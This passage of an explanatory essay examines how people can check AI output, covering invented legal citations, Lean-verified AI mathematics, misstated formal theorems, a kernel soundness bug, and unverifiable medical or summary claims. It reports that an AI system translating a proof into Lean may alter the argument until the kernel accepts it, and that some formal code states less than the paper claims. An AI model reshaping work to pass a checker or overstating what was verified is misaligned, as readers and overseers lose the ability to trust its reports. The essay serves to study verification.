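That may well be right about invented cases, but the database can only include errors that somebody noticed. A judge who can't find a cited decision knows immediately that something is wrong. The judge or the opposing lawyer has to read a real decision to notice that it was misdescribed. A falling count is therefore good evidence that lawyers file fewer invented cases, but weak evidence that they misdescribe fewer real ones.

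Even after someone else finds an error, people sometimes repair only what is easiest to see. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing contained nonexistent quotations from real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. His firm had its own AI policy and had given training to over 200 people, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500. In another case, which Mike Masnick reported on the website Techdirt in June 2026, lawyers who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

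### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to letting people rely on AI without trusting it. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, with every definition and step precise enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel then verifies that each step follows from the axioms and what came before. A reader doesn't need to follow the proof or know anything about its author.

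Until recently, writing a proof that the Lean proof checker could verify took so much work that few mathematicians bothered. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that AI has made it practical for them to verify their own papers. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics to build on.

A release by OpenAI shows what formal checking can add. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked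 in Lean* (2026) points out. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A few lines of Lean seem to state it correctly:

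for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well formed, though no valid proof of it could exist. A slip that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and the reader may think it establishes more than it does.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Lean has therefore not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

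Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. When the company Axiom produced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem, the definitions needed to understand the statement ran to about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most intricate definitions carefully. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's smaller audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

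A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper and use it elsewhere, though it makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

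The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, a bug caused Lean to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that a week-old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that the checker's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after they received the bug report.

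Since then they have made such failures much less likely. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with several separate kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs it works properly. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by the kernel's creator, reports that mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They still had to trust the checkers and read the statement of the theorem, but they didn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

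### Why most questions have no such checker

A proof checker needs an exact statement of the claim and rules that settle it from the proof alone. Most questions people ask chatbots lack at least one of these. Illingworth's workshop findings can't be derived from axioms, so a reader has to look at his paper. Whether a patient should change her medication depends on clinical trials, her medical history and how much she minds the side effects. A computer could check that a recommendation follows from a list of premises, but that check wouldn't catch a hallucinated premise.

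Some answers can be only partly checked. A programmer can test code that a model has written, although her tests cover only the inputs she thought of. An accountant can recalculate a total, but that won't reveal an invoice that the chatbot left out.

Omissions take particularly long to find. If a chatbot summarises a 100-page report and gives a page number for each claim, the user can check any claim in a minute or two. But to find out whether the summary leaves out something important, she may have to read all 100 pages. Using AI isn't worthwhile if checking its output takes as much work as doing the task without it.

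Checking an answer, where that is possible, usually means relying on somebody else. When Yun and Bickmore asked people how they validated health information from the internet, the most common answer, given by 40 of 132, was to consult a health professional. A patient who takes a chatbot's advice to her doctor still has to trust the doctor, but the doctor can examine her and ask about her history, and has to answer for the advice if it is wrong.
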